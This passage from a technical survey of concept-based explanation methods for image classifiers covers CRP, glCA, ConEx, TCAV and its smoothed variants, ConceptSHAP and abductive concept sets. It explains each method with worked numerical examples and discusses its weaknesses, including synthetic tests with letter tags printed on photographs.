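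Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. The channel maps located "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, dots on the torso, and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. The "red spot" map also highlighted a red stripe in the tail. The dots were the most relevant feature.

People chose these names by looking at example images. The examples are usually the images that activate a channel most, but Achtibat and colleagues collect those in which the channel is most relevant to a class. They add up the channel's relevance over all positions in each image, sort the images by the total, keep the top few and mask everything except the relevant region. The two collections can differ. For a group of channels in VGG16, the most activating images suggested white strokes of any kind, while the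 images with the most relevance showed white strokes in written characters.

Producing one map per channel can give too many maps to inspect. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) counted about 8,000 maps for a single image in a ResNet-34. They ranked the maps by total relevance, kept the highest-ranked and reduced these to ten with non-negative matrix factorisation.

### Present but not used

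A channel can be highly active without supporting the class. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in VGG16 that all respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, all four were active in partly the same places. For the "remote control" logit, two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For laptops, the keyboard channel supported the class and the round-button channels counted against it. The fourth channel was relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Activation maps would have shown buttons for all four channels, but not that keyboard keys were evidence against a remote control.

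A network may reach the same answer without a concept that has high relevance. In a watermarked photograph of a safe, several channels that respond to white lettering had positive relevance for "safe". Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and concluded that the lettering had helped but was not decisive.

### Channels that respond to several patterns

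CRP treats each channel as one concept, which Achtibat and colleagues present as a simplification. Channel 361, one of their channels for lettering, was also relevant for spider webs and for pumas, where it responded to the whiskers. A name such as "thin white lines" might cover all three uses. But someone who named the channel "watermark" and removed it might make the network worse at recognising pumas.

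Some channels have no such common name. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. When a network learns more patterns than it has channels, patterns that rarely occur in the same picture can share a channel with little confusion. A CRP map for this channel would still show where its relevance went, but the meaning of that location would be unclear.

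To detect such channels, Hesse and colleagues compute, for each class, the average relevance of every channel in the preceding layer to the channel under study. The lists for clocks and cauliflowers would be similar if both classes activated the channel through the same earlier channels. Their cosine similarity was 0.47, just below the chosen threshold of 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues then replace the channel with two copies, each without the incoming weights that mainly serve the other pattern, and add a correction to keep the network's output the same. Across the channels they split in this layer, the copy for one class averaged 114 per cent of the original activation on images of that class and −9 per cent on images of the other. Because the method compares classes, it cannot detect two unrelated patterns that occur within a single class.

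*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does not use class labels. It takes the 100 images that activate a channel most, computes the relevance of the preceding layer's channels for each image, and clusters the images by those relevances. One channel's images separated into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and boars. Clusters based on relevance were more coherent than clusters based on activations, which also reflect things in the picture that the channel ignores. But the user sets the number of clusters in advance, so the method will also split a channel that responds to only one pattern.

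### Projecting relevance onto a concept vector

The map for a single channel shows only part of a concept that is spread over many. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, therefore replace CRP's filter with a concept vector. Their method, glCA, propagates relevance down to the vector's layer, projects it onto the vector,

$$R_{\mathrm{CAV}} = R \cdot v_c,$$

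and propagates the result to the pixels.

If the relevance at one position is (6, 1) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), an ordinary vector projection would give (4.32, 3.24). The total rises from 7 to 7.56, so the method does not conserve relevance. Motzkus and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see the projection as a filter that removes information unrelated to the concept. In this example, however, it also raises the second channel's relevance to 3.24, although that channel contributed only 1 to the score. A glCA map is therefore a better guide to where a concept is than to how much it contributed.

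The map also depends heavily on the concept vector. In an object detector, maps made with a linear classifier's vectors changed considerably from layer to layer. Maps made with PatCAV, a vector that points along the difference of means, were more stable but also covered other parts of the object and the background. An average over pictures of wheels includes the cars around them, so the difference of means can be stable but represent wheels together with their usual surroundings.

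### Multiplying a concept map by relevance

ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, combines a map of where the concept is present with a map of where the class score came from. Let $F_i$ be the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, $p^c_i$ the concept vector's average weight for map $i$, and $R^k_i$ the relevance of map $i$ for class $k$. Leaving out a tiny constant in the denominator, the formulas are

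$$M^c = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_i p^c_i F_i\big)}{n^c}\right), \qquad C_{c,k} = M^c \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(p^c_i)\,R^k_i,$$

where $n^c$ is the highest value that the expression above it reaches for the average activations of the concept's example segments. ConEx computes both formulas at every position.

Multiplication removes regions that meet only one of the two conditions. A patch of grass may have high relevance for "zebra", but if nothing there matches "striped", the product is zero. The resulting maps are more specific to the concept than an ordinary heatmap, but they don't show the two values that were multiplied. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

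| Place | Concept map | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Mane | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Striped towel | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the product of the two maps, the clearly striped flank looks the same as the mane, which barely matches the concept but has high relevance. The towel and the grass also look alike, although only the towel has stripes. Showing the two maps side by side would let users tell these regions apart.

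Multiplying the concept map by the relevance can also exaggerate differences between regions. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions, so a channel's relevance at each position is its activation there times a factor that is the same everywhere. Suppose a concept depends on one channel, with an activation of 4 on the flank and 2 on the fence. The concept map and the relevance are then each twice as high on the flank, provided the map stays below its limit of 1. Their product is four times as high, although the flank contributed only twice as much to the logit. If the activations were equal, the products would correctly be equal too, because this network's logit does not depend on where the stripes appear in the last layer.

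To explain the whole prediction, ConEx adds up the maps of all the class's concepts:

$$\text{final map} = \sum_c w_{c,k}\,C_{c,k},$$

where $w_{c,k}$ is the relative fall in the class probability after removing the concept's region. The signs can cause trouble here. A concept that counts against the class might have a weight of −0.5. Its relevance is probably negative too, giving a product such as −4 at some position. The formula then adds +2 to the final map, so evidence against the class looks like evidence for it.

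### A frisbee and a dog

A concept's location is especially informative when it lies outside the object. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) applied CRP to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. For each channel, they computed a context score, the share of the channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object's box.

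One detector's "frisbee" detections relied on channels that respond to dogs. Dreyer and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they edited the dog out of a photograph, the model no longer detected the frisbee. When they left the pictures unedited and set the dog channels to zero, the frisbee logit fell by about 6 per cent in pictures with a dog and hardly changed in pictures without one. The channel test had a smaller effect, probably because it switched off only a few channels, while editing removed the dog entirely. Together, the two tests show reliance on the background much more convincingly than the map alone.

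Such shortcuts probably come from the training data. Switching off "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off "surfboard" channels affected person detections. In the training pictures, 97 per cent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appeared with a surfboard. Using glCA, Motzkus and colleagues found that some "person" detections in another detector drew on surfboards, skis and a stop sign, but they inferred this from the maps.

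Dreyer and colleagues also tested the context scores by altering the backgrounds of pictures and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. Scores from CRP maps differed from this measure by 16 to 20 percentage points, and scores from activation maps by 36 to 48. The activation maps overestimated the role of the background because they also highlighted other objects, such as a second giraffe outside the box. But the activation-map scores correlated with the measure nearly as well, at 65 per cent against 69 for CRP. The comparison somewhat favours CRP, because the measure uses relevance, as CRP does.

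### Coarse grids and large receptive fields

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a map from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has seven by seven cells. Each cell covers an area 32 pixels wide, which may include both a zebra's leg and the bar next to it. Software usually enlarges the map into a smooth patch of colour, which looks more precise but adds no information.

A cell's value also depends on pixels outside the cell. The area of the image that affects a value is called its receptive field. It covers 9 pixels after one three-by-three convolution, 25 after two and 49 after three, and pooling makes it grow faster. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the receptive field is larger than the whole photograph. A cell on the fence may therefore be bright partly because of the zebra beside it.

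CRP and glCA avoid the coarse grid by tracing relevance back to the pixels. Their maps are sharper, but each layer they pass through needs a rule for distributing relevance, and different rules can produce different maps.

### The choice of rule

Three common alternatives to the basic rule change how negative contributions or small totals affect the result. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, which dampens noise but loses some relevance. The gamma rule increases the positive weights. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions. The table applies all three rules to the earlier example of a unit with a relevance of 10, using an unusually large epsilon to make its effect visible.

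| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 2 | −4 | 10 |
| Epsilon = 1 | 10 | 1.67 | −3.33 | 8.33 |
| Gamma = 1 | 10 | 1.67 | −1.67 | 10 |
| $z^+$ | 8.57 | 1.43 | 0 | 10 |

The $z^+$ rule gives clean maps, but they can be nearly the same for different classes, which is a serious weakness. Sixt and colleagues used a version of the rule to explain VGG16's outputs for two classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical. This happens because each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and multiplying by many such matrices turns different starting points towards the same direction. Suppose each layer passes 60 per cent of a unit's relevance straight down and 40 per cent to its neighbour. The starting points (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After three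 layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the map hardly depends on which class it started from.

Sixt and colleagues also replaced the weights of the last layers with random numbers and found that maps from several such rules barely changed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that some similarity is expected, because randomising the top layers only mildly affects certain statistics of the activations. This is a fair objection to the randomisation test, but it doesn't explain the cat and spaniel result, because those maps came from a fully trained network.

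The problem could affect CRP as well. Motzkus and colleagues follow common practice and use the epsilon rule for deep layers and $z^+$ for the convolutional layers below. The maps of two channels that are active in the same place may then become more alike as relevance propagates back to the pixels, even if the channels respond to different features there.

No rule is best in every respect. In their study of object detectors, Dreyer and colleagues set channels to zero in order of relevance. Ranking the channels with the epsilon rule changed the output most in three of the four networks, but the rule's scores varied roughly two to three times as much within a class as the $z^+$ rule's. They consider the gamma rule a good compromise.

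*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies the main problem with these variants as having to adjust or mix rules for each dataset. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) advises users to change the rule if the heatmaps are too diffuse, and otherwise to choose the rule that does best when they remove pixels in order of relevance. Judging heatmaps by appearance risks favoring a map because it matches what people expect. Pixel removal is a safer criterion, but if users choose a rule this way, they cannot use the same test as independent evidence that the map is correct.

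### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. In every layer, a step called attention mixes information from all the tokens. After a few layers, the token for a patch of fence may carry information about a zebra elsewhere in the image, so a map of which tokens match "striped" may not show where the stripes are. Elisha and colleagues call localisation in these networks an open challenge. For transformers, they average the sixth-layer tokens that overlap a concept's segment and use the result only to build concept vectors and global explanations.

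Relevance propagation also needs changes, because the basic rule divides a sum of activations multiplied by fixed weights. Attention computes its weights from the image, so both factors in each product depend on the input. Researchers have found ways to handle this, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) reports that the gamma rule has recently provided highly faithful explanations for transformers. These adaptations can trace a class score back to the pixels, but ConEx also multiplies relevance by a concept map, which still requires each token to describe its own patch of the image.

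## Scoring a concept for a class or a whole model

A method has to combine results from many photographs to describe how a network treats a class. Methods differ in what they combine and in what "global" covers, which can be one class at one layer, one class across several layers, or all classes at once.

### Counting signs

Kim and colleagues use the TCAV score, the share of a class's photographs in which the concept sensitivity is positive:

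$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ contains the photographs labelled $k$. If a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 180 of 200 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. A score near 0 means that the step would almost never raise the logit, and 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. The score covers one class at one layer, because every layer needs its own concept vector.

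Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to reduce false positives and report only the concepts that pass.

With so many runs, even a tiny effect can pass the test. Suppose the scores average 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs. With 500 runs, the standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.009$, so the average is more than three standard errors above 0.5 and highly significant. With ten runs, the same average would be less than half a standard error above 0.5. The runs also share the same concept pictures, so the test can't detect a bias in those pictures.

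### Very different concepts can both score 1

The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the sensitivities. De Santis and colleagues point out that "grass" and "dimples" might have identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction. If the sensitivity is 5 for dimples and 0.001 for grass in every photograph, both concepts score 1.

This problem is unavoidable in the last feature maps of ResNet-50, where every photograph has the same sensitivity, so a single vector can only score 0 or 1. Averaging over many runs gives values in between, but they reflect how often a new batch of random pictures reversed the sensitivity's sign, not how much the concept matters.

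Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines such a score as the average sensitivity over the images the network assigns to the class, and tests it against the result for random images. This separates the grass from the dimples, but positive and negative values can cancel, and the score still averages slopes rather than contributions.

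### Why more pictures may not steady the score

Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Suppose a class has four photographs with sensitivities of 2, 1, 0.01 and −0.01. Three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A slightly different concept vector could change the score to 1 by raising every sensitivity by 0.02, or to 0.5 by lowering every sensitivity by 0.02.

Wenkmann and Garreau found this instability in real networks. As they added random pictures, the variance of the sensitivities fell roughly as $1/N$, like that of the vectors, but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to photographs whose sensitivity is at or near zero.

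To see why, suppose the noise in a sensitivity has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. If the true sensitivity is 0.01, its estimate is positive in 54 per cent of runs with 100 random pictures, 84 per cent with 10,000, and practically all with a million. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is positive in half the runs however large $N$ is. So only photographs with a sensitivity of exactly zero stay unstable however large $N$ is, but Wenkmann and Garreau used at most 300 random pictures per vector, and at that size a sensitivity of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from zero. Adding more zebra photographs doesn't necessarily help, because they all share one concept vector, and errors in it can change the sign of many sensitivities at once.

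Averaging the scores of $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed set of random pictures across many runs of modest size.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues replace the sign with $\Phi$, the standard normal distribution function. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a borderline photograph counts as about half. For the four photographs, $\Phi$ gives 0.977, 0.841, 0.504 and 0.496, which average 0.70. Raising or lowering every sensitivity by 0.02 changes this average by less than 0.01.

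A plain $\Phi$ depends on an arbitrary scale, however. Doubling all the network's logits would leave its predictions the same but change the score. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity $S_i$ by $\tau_i$, its standard deviation over different draws of the example pictures:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of photographs and $\kappa$ sets how steep the curve is. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score. They recommend one of two values:

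- With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior expectation about its value.
- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average of $s$ separate TCAV runs, and its variance is no larger.

The table applies these formulas to the four photographs, assuming that $\tau_i$ is 0.02 for each and that $s$ is 5.

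| Score | Original vector | All sensitivities +0.02 | All sensitivities −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (ordinary TCAV) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Plain $\Phi$ | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| $\kappa = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| $\kappa = 1/2$ | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Both recommended settings vary less than the sign but much more than the plain curve. More data would not fully remove this variation. For a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero, the paper's formulas give a variance of 0.25 for the sign, 0.083 for $\kappa = 1$ and 0.032 for $\kappa = 1/2$, whatever the number of example pictures. The variance stays constant because $\tau_i$ shrinks with the noise, which makes the curve steeper at the same rate. With a fixed scale, the variance would go to zero as examples were added, but there is no obvious way to choose that scale.

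With $\kappa = 1$, the score is best read as confidence about the direction of a concept's effect. It still doesn't measure importance, because it divides by the noise. With enough example pictures, a sensitivity of 0.001 can be many standard deviations above zero, and "grass" will again score close to 1 alongside "dimples".

### One large sample or many small ones

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the example pictures over many runs. If a user divides 400 pictures into five batches of 80, each batch gives a vector with five times the variance of one based on all 400. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is above zero by twice the standard deviation of the full-sample estimate. The estimated sign is then correct in 98 per cent of draws with the full sample, but only 81 per cent with a batch. The average over five runs varies less than a single sign, but it is biased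 towards 0.5.

They recommend computing one vector from all the pictures and using the smooth curve. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the average that $s$ batches would be expected to produce, given the vector from the full sample. It therefore has the same bias as the separate runs but avoids the extra random variation from the batches. For the photograph above, its expected value is also 0.81, while $\kappa = 1$ gives 0.92. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still makes sense for anyone who counts signs, because a single run with all the pictures leaves the borderline photographs unstable.

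Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on a ResNet-18 with a newly trained classifier for birds. They used ten visual attributes and ten species, and redrew the example pictures 250 times per setting. Scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with the setting that imitates five runs. The concept rankings hardly changed, so smoothing matters mainly for borderline scores.

The experiment also showed a source of error that smoothing can't correct. An attribute such as a wing colour is more common in some species than in others, so a pooled reference vector, computed from all the birds together, may partly represent species. Schnoor and colleagues also computed a balanced reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging over species. The two references sometimes gave considerably different shares of positive sensitivities. The setting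 $\kappa = 1$ did especially well when judged against the pooled reference, but the more cautious setting was generally more robust when judged against the balanced one.

### Which photographs to average

A class-level score can also be the average of a concept's attributions over many images; Visual-TCAV uses 200. Averaging preserves the difference in size between the attributions for "grass" and "dimples", but the result depends heavily on which images are averaged.

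For concepts that appear only in some images of a class, De Santis and colleagues use only images that contain the concept. They measured "pews" and "fresco" on church interiors and "steeple" on exteriors, so that the scores would not depend on how common each concept is. Averaging over all images of the class instead can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 per cent of church photographs show a steeple that contributes 0.4, and the other 70 per cent show pews that contribute 0.2. The steeple scores twice as high as the pews when each is measured only on photographs that contain it, but over all the photographs the steeple averages 0.12 and the pews 0.14.

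Both rankings are useful. The average over images with the concept estimates how strongly the network relies on a steeple when it detects one, while the average over all images also reflects how often it detects one. But selecting images by what people see in them can hide mistakes. If the network responds to a church tower's scaffolding as though it were a steeple, a user who keeps only photographs with real steeples may miss the error.

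Methods also differ in whether they group images by true label, as Kim and colleagues do, or by the network's output, as the magnitude score and CRAFT do. If the network classifies an ox as a dalmatian, the image counts towards "ox" under the first grouping and "dalmatian" under the second. Grouping by output is better for explaining the network's mistakes.

An average can hide differences between subgroups as well as single exceptions. If "grass" contributes 0.5 in savannah photographs and nothing in zoo photographs, a class with equal numbers of both has an average of 0.25. A network in which grass contributed 0.25 to every photograph would get the same score, but it would probably behave differently on zoo photographs. The TCAV score has a similar problem, because a score of 0.5 can mean that a concept strongly supports the class in half the photographs and strongly opposes it in the rest.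 A histogram of the individual scores, which the method has already computed, would show the difference.

Each of these averages is also specific to one layer. De Santis and colleagues plotted theirs for the last seven layers of each network. Attributions were typically highest in the final layer, but "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes had higher attributions for "golf ball" in earlier layers, so a user who looked only at the final layer could underestimate both concepts.

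### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The attributions of overlapping concepts can add up to more than the prediction they are meant to explain. ConceptSHAP, a method by Yeh and colleagues, avoids this by dividing a fixed total among the concepts. The total is the completeness score $\eta$, which measures how much of the network's accuracy above chance can be recovered from a set of concepts. For $m$ concepts, the share of concept $i$ is its Shapley value:

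$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain from adding concept $i$ to a set $S$ of other concepts. The fraction in front averages these gains over every possible order of adding the concepts.

Suppose "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "mane" alone 0.3, and both together 0.8. Adding "striped" first gains 0.6, and adding it second gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so its share is 0.55. The share of "mane" is the average of 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.25, and the two shares sum to 0.8. Yeh and colleagues show that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions at once:

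- The shares sum to the total.
- Interchangeable concepts get equal shares.
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- The shares for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the weighted sums of the separate shares.

A concept's share still depends on which others are in the set. If "black and white" carries the same information as "striped", each gets 0.3 instead of one getting 0.6, and a user might wrongly conclude that stripes matter only half as much as they do. Yeh and colleagues reduce this problem by removing near-duplicates. In a network that classifies 50 kinds of animal, this cut 70 discovered concepts to 53. Calculating the shares exactly for 53 concepts would require measuring the completeness of about nine quadrillion sets, so the shares have to be estimated.

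Shapley values can also detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present. With two concepts $a$ and $b$, one such function is $a + b - 2ab$. Its slope along $a$ is 1 when only $a$ is present and −1 when only $b$ is present, so the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5, as if $a$ had no effect. ConceptSHAP gives each concept half the credit, because neither is useful without the other.

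ConceptSHAP can score a concept for the whole model, meaning all its classes, although the concepts still come from one layer. It can also score a concept for each class separately, and the average of these scores, weighted by class size, equals the score for the whole model. In the animal network, a concept resembling grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. But completeness measures accuracy against the true labels, so a concept that mainly leads the network to wrong labels may get a low or even negative score.

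### One disturbance for a whole class

TCAV and Visual-TCAV analyse each photograph separately before combining the results. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, doubt that this gives a global explanation, because gradients describe the network only close to each photograph and separate analyses ignore what the photographs have in common. Their method, Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), searches for a single small pattern $\delta$ that, when subtracted from the photographs of a class, changes the network's output on as many of them as possible. The pattern must also work after slight rotation or added noise.

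Each unit's importance is then the average fall in its activation:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_j(x_i) - f_j(x_i - \delta)\big),$$

with negative values set to zero. AfI adds up these values for each feature map and uses the totals as weights to combine the maps into one detector for the class. To score "striped", it measures how much the detector's output for striped pictures differs from its output for a comparison set. It adds up the differences over all the middle layers, so the score covers one class but not just one layer.

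Wu and colleagues tested AfI on 100 ImageNet classes. The patterns reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 88 to 10 per cent. A small network given only the detector's output was 96 per cent accurate at predicting whether an image belonged to the class, compared with 89 per cent for a detector built from averaged gradients. Removing AfI's five highest-ranked concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing TCAV's top five in all three networks tested.

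These results suggest that AfI finds feature maps that matter for the class. The step from feature maps to concepts is less convincing. A concept scores high if the detector responds to it differently than to the comparison pictures, but the measure of difference is unsigned, so an unusually weak response can also score high. The pattern $\delta$ is also an adversarial attack, so it may suppress units in ways that no natural change to a photograph would.

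### Sets of concepts that are enough, or needed

Separate scores for each concept can't show that a network needs stripes and a mane together, or that grass alone would also be enough. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore explains predictions with sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that keeps the label the same when all other concepts are erased from the activations. Minimal means that no concept in the set can be left out. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label.

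Suppose a network outputs "zebra" when it detects either grass or both stripes and a mane, and a photograph contains all three. The abductive explanations are {stripes, mane} and {grass}. The contrastive explanations are {stripes, grass} and {mane, grass}, because changing the label requires removing the grass and either the stripes or the mane. Erasing one concept at a time would leave the label unchanged and wrongly suggest that none of the three matters.

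Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the label stays the same for every combination of the other concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional concept. Canizales and colleagues avoid testing them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original label. A single run with all the other concepts erased is then enough. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the class. Suppose "striped" adds 5 to a score, "spotted" subtracts 4, "mane" adds 3, and the network outputs "zebra" above 2. The network outputs "zebra" with all three concepts present (a score of 4) and with "striped" alone (5), but not with only "striped" and "spotted" (1).

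To go beyond single images, Canizales and colleagues count how many images each set of concepts explains. The images share what they call a behaviour, such as deer that the network classified correctly or trucks that it mislabelled. A "global" explanation can therefore cover less than a class, which is useful for studying one kind of mistake. They also count the presence of a concept, such as "forest", separately from its absence.

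They tested the method on three types of network, using photographs of animals and vehicles and satellite images. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but a few were enough to cover most images. For each of the four behaviours they examined most closely, there was at least one erasure method with which five or fewer explanations covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. When the researchers mixed images from several behaviours, the coverage of individual explanations fell, which suggests that the explanations were specific to the behaviour and that mixing subgroups would have hidden them.

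The full coverage applies only to images that the method could process. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, turns words into concept vectors. Two linear maps translate the network's activations into CLIP's space and back, and the researchers left out images whose label changed even with no concepts erased. Some results are also strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" appearing among the most widely shared explanations for satellite images of annual crops. The network may respond to something that resembles these concepts in CLIP's space, or the vectors may not represent what their names suggest.

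Whether a set of concepts is sufficient also depends on the vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts. One of the erasure methods leaves unchanged every part of the activations that is orthogonal to the concept vectors. If {harbour} is sufficient for "ship", the model still predicts "ship" from "harbour" together with this remainder, which no concept in the vocabulary describes. "Harbour" matters, because a smallest sufficient set contains nothing superfluous, but the prediction may also depend heavily on the remainder.

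## Tests on models whose reasoning is known

A network trained on ordinary photographs of zebras could be using any feature that tends to appear in them. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by making their own training pictures. Suppose every taxi in the training set has a "T" printed on it and nothing else does. If the trained network labels a cucumber as a taxi once someone prints a "T" on it, the network is using the "T". An explanation method should therefore give the "T" a high score. A method that fails in this simple case is unlikely to do better in harder ones.

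### Letters printed on photographs

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV in this way, with photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, the same three classes Kim and colleagues had used to test TCAV. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size and position: a cyan "C" for cucumbers, a magenta "T" for taxis and a purple "Z" for zebras. The researchers made five versions of the training set, with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images, and trained a separate network with six convolutional layers on each.

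The more images carry a tag, the better the tag predicts the label, but this doesn't determine how much a network will rely on it. To test this reliance, De Santis and colleagues gave each network 200 wrongly tagged test images per class: cucumbers with a "T", taxis with a "Z" and zebras with a "C". A network relies more on the object if it still labels these images correctly, and more on the tag if its accuracy collapses. They call this result an approximated ground truth. They then applied Visual-TCAV to the last convolutional layer to estimate how much the objects and the tags contributed to the logits on the same images.

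Accuracy fell for all three classes as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks labelled as taxis, so even a small share of tagged images was enough to make a network rely on the "T". The attributions for "cucumber" and "T" closely followed this pattern. The attribution for "zebra" fell along with the accuracy on zebras, while the attribution for "C" rose. Accuracy on taxis stayed high in every network except the one trained only on tagged images, and the attribution for "taxi" followed the same pattern.

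The TCAV scores matched the accuracies only for the network trained without tags, where they were high for the objects and neutral or negative for the tags. In the other four networks, the scores were high for both, although accuracy differed greatly among those networks. A score that counts only signs can't reflect a gradual shift from object to tag. The high scores for both aren't strictly errors, because a more taxi-like object and a clearer "T" can both raise the taxi logit in the same network.

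Because the researchers had placed the tags themselves, they could also check the concept maps. In the fully tagged network, the overlap between map and tag was 0.43 for the "C" and 0.45 for the "T", where 1 is a perfect match. On images without the tag, the maps were almost empty, with average values of 0.003 and 0.001. When the researchers instead stretched each map to its own minimum and maximum, these values rose to 0.44 and 0.27, so a user would have seen letters that weren't there.

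In a further test, GPT-5 judged from each explanation whether the object or the tag had mattered more. De Santis and colleagues limited the test to cucumbers and taxis, and to the untagged and fully tagged networks, where the answer was clear. GPT-5 was right for 98 per cent of Visual-TCAV's explanations, 72 per cent of Grad-CAM's heatmaps and 66 per cent of those from integrated gradients. The comparison is uneven because Visual-TCAV supplied a map and a number for each concept, so GPT-5 could pick the larger number. With a heatmap, it had to judge from one coloured overlay.

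### The ignored "Z"

In the fully tagged training set, the "Z" identified zebras perfectly, but the network trained on it ignored the "Z". It output "zebra" for any image without a "C" or a "T". Recognising two of the tags is enough to tell the three classes apart.

The wrongly tagged images alone could not have shown this. The table compares a network that reads all three tags with one that reads only "C" and "T" and outputs "zebra" when it finds neither.

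| Image | Reads all three tags | Reads only "C" and "T" |
|---|---|---|
| Cucumber with "T" | taxi | taxi |
| Zebra with "C" | cucumber | cucumber |
| Taxi with "Z" | zebra | zebra |
| Taxi without a tag | no tag to read | zebra |

The two networks would give identical outputs on every training image and every wrongly tagged one. By the experiment's criterion, if a network labels a taxi with a "Z" as a zebra, the "Z" mattered more than the taxi and should have a high attribution. Visual-TCAV gave it almost none, and Grad-CAM and integrated gradients didn't highlight it either. Visual-TCAV's result would have counted as a mistake if the researchers had not also known how the network treated images without a "Z".

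Inferring a network's reasoning from its training data is therefore risky. The data show which features would be enough to get the labels right, but when there are several, the network may use only some of them. Visual-TCAV's result for the "Z" was correct, but the method could not identify the real reason for the label because it attributes nothing to an absent letter.

Accuracy is also a crude measure of how much a feature matters. Suppose that in every wrongly tagged image the object adds 3 to the correct logit, the tag adds 2.9 to a wrong one, and nothing else differs. Accuracy is then 100 per cent, but if the tag adds 3.1 instead, it drops to zero, although the contributions have hardly changed. An attribution method that correctly reported nearly equal contributions in both cases would seem inaccurate because its results didn't reflect this drop. Contributions vary between real images,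 so accuracy falls more gradually, but it still measures only how often the object outweighs the tag, not by how much.

### Shapes the network has to use

Yeh and colleagues avoided the problem of the ignored tag by making every relevant feature necessary. They generated pictures from 15 kinds of shape, each present with probability one half, in random colours and places. Each picture had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. One label, for example, was "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. Adding or removing either shape always changes that label, so a network must use both to get it right on every picture. The other labels make the remaining three relevant shapes necessary in the same way.

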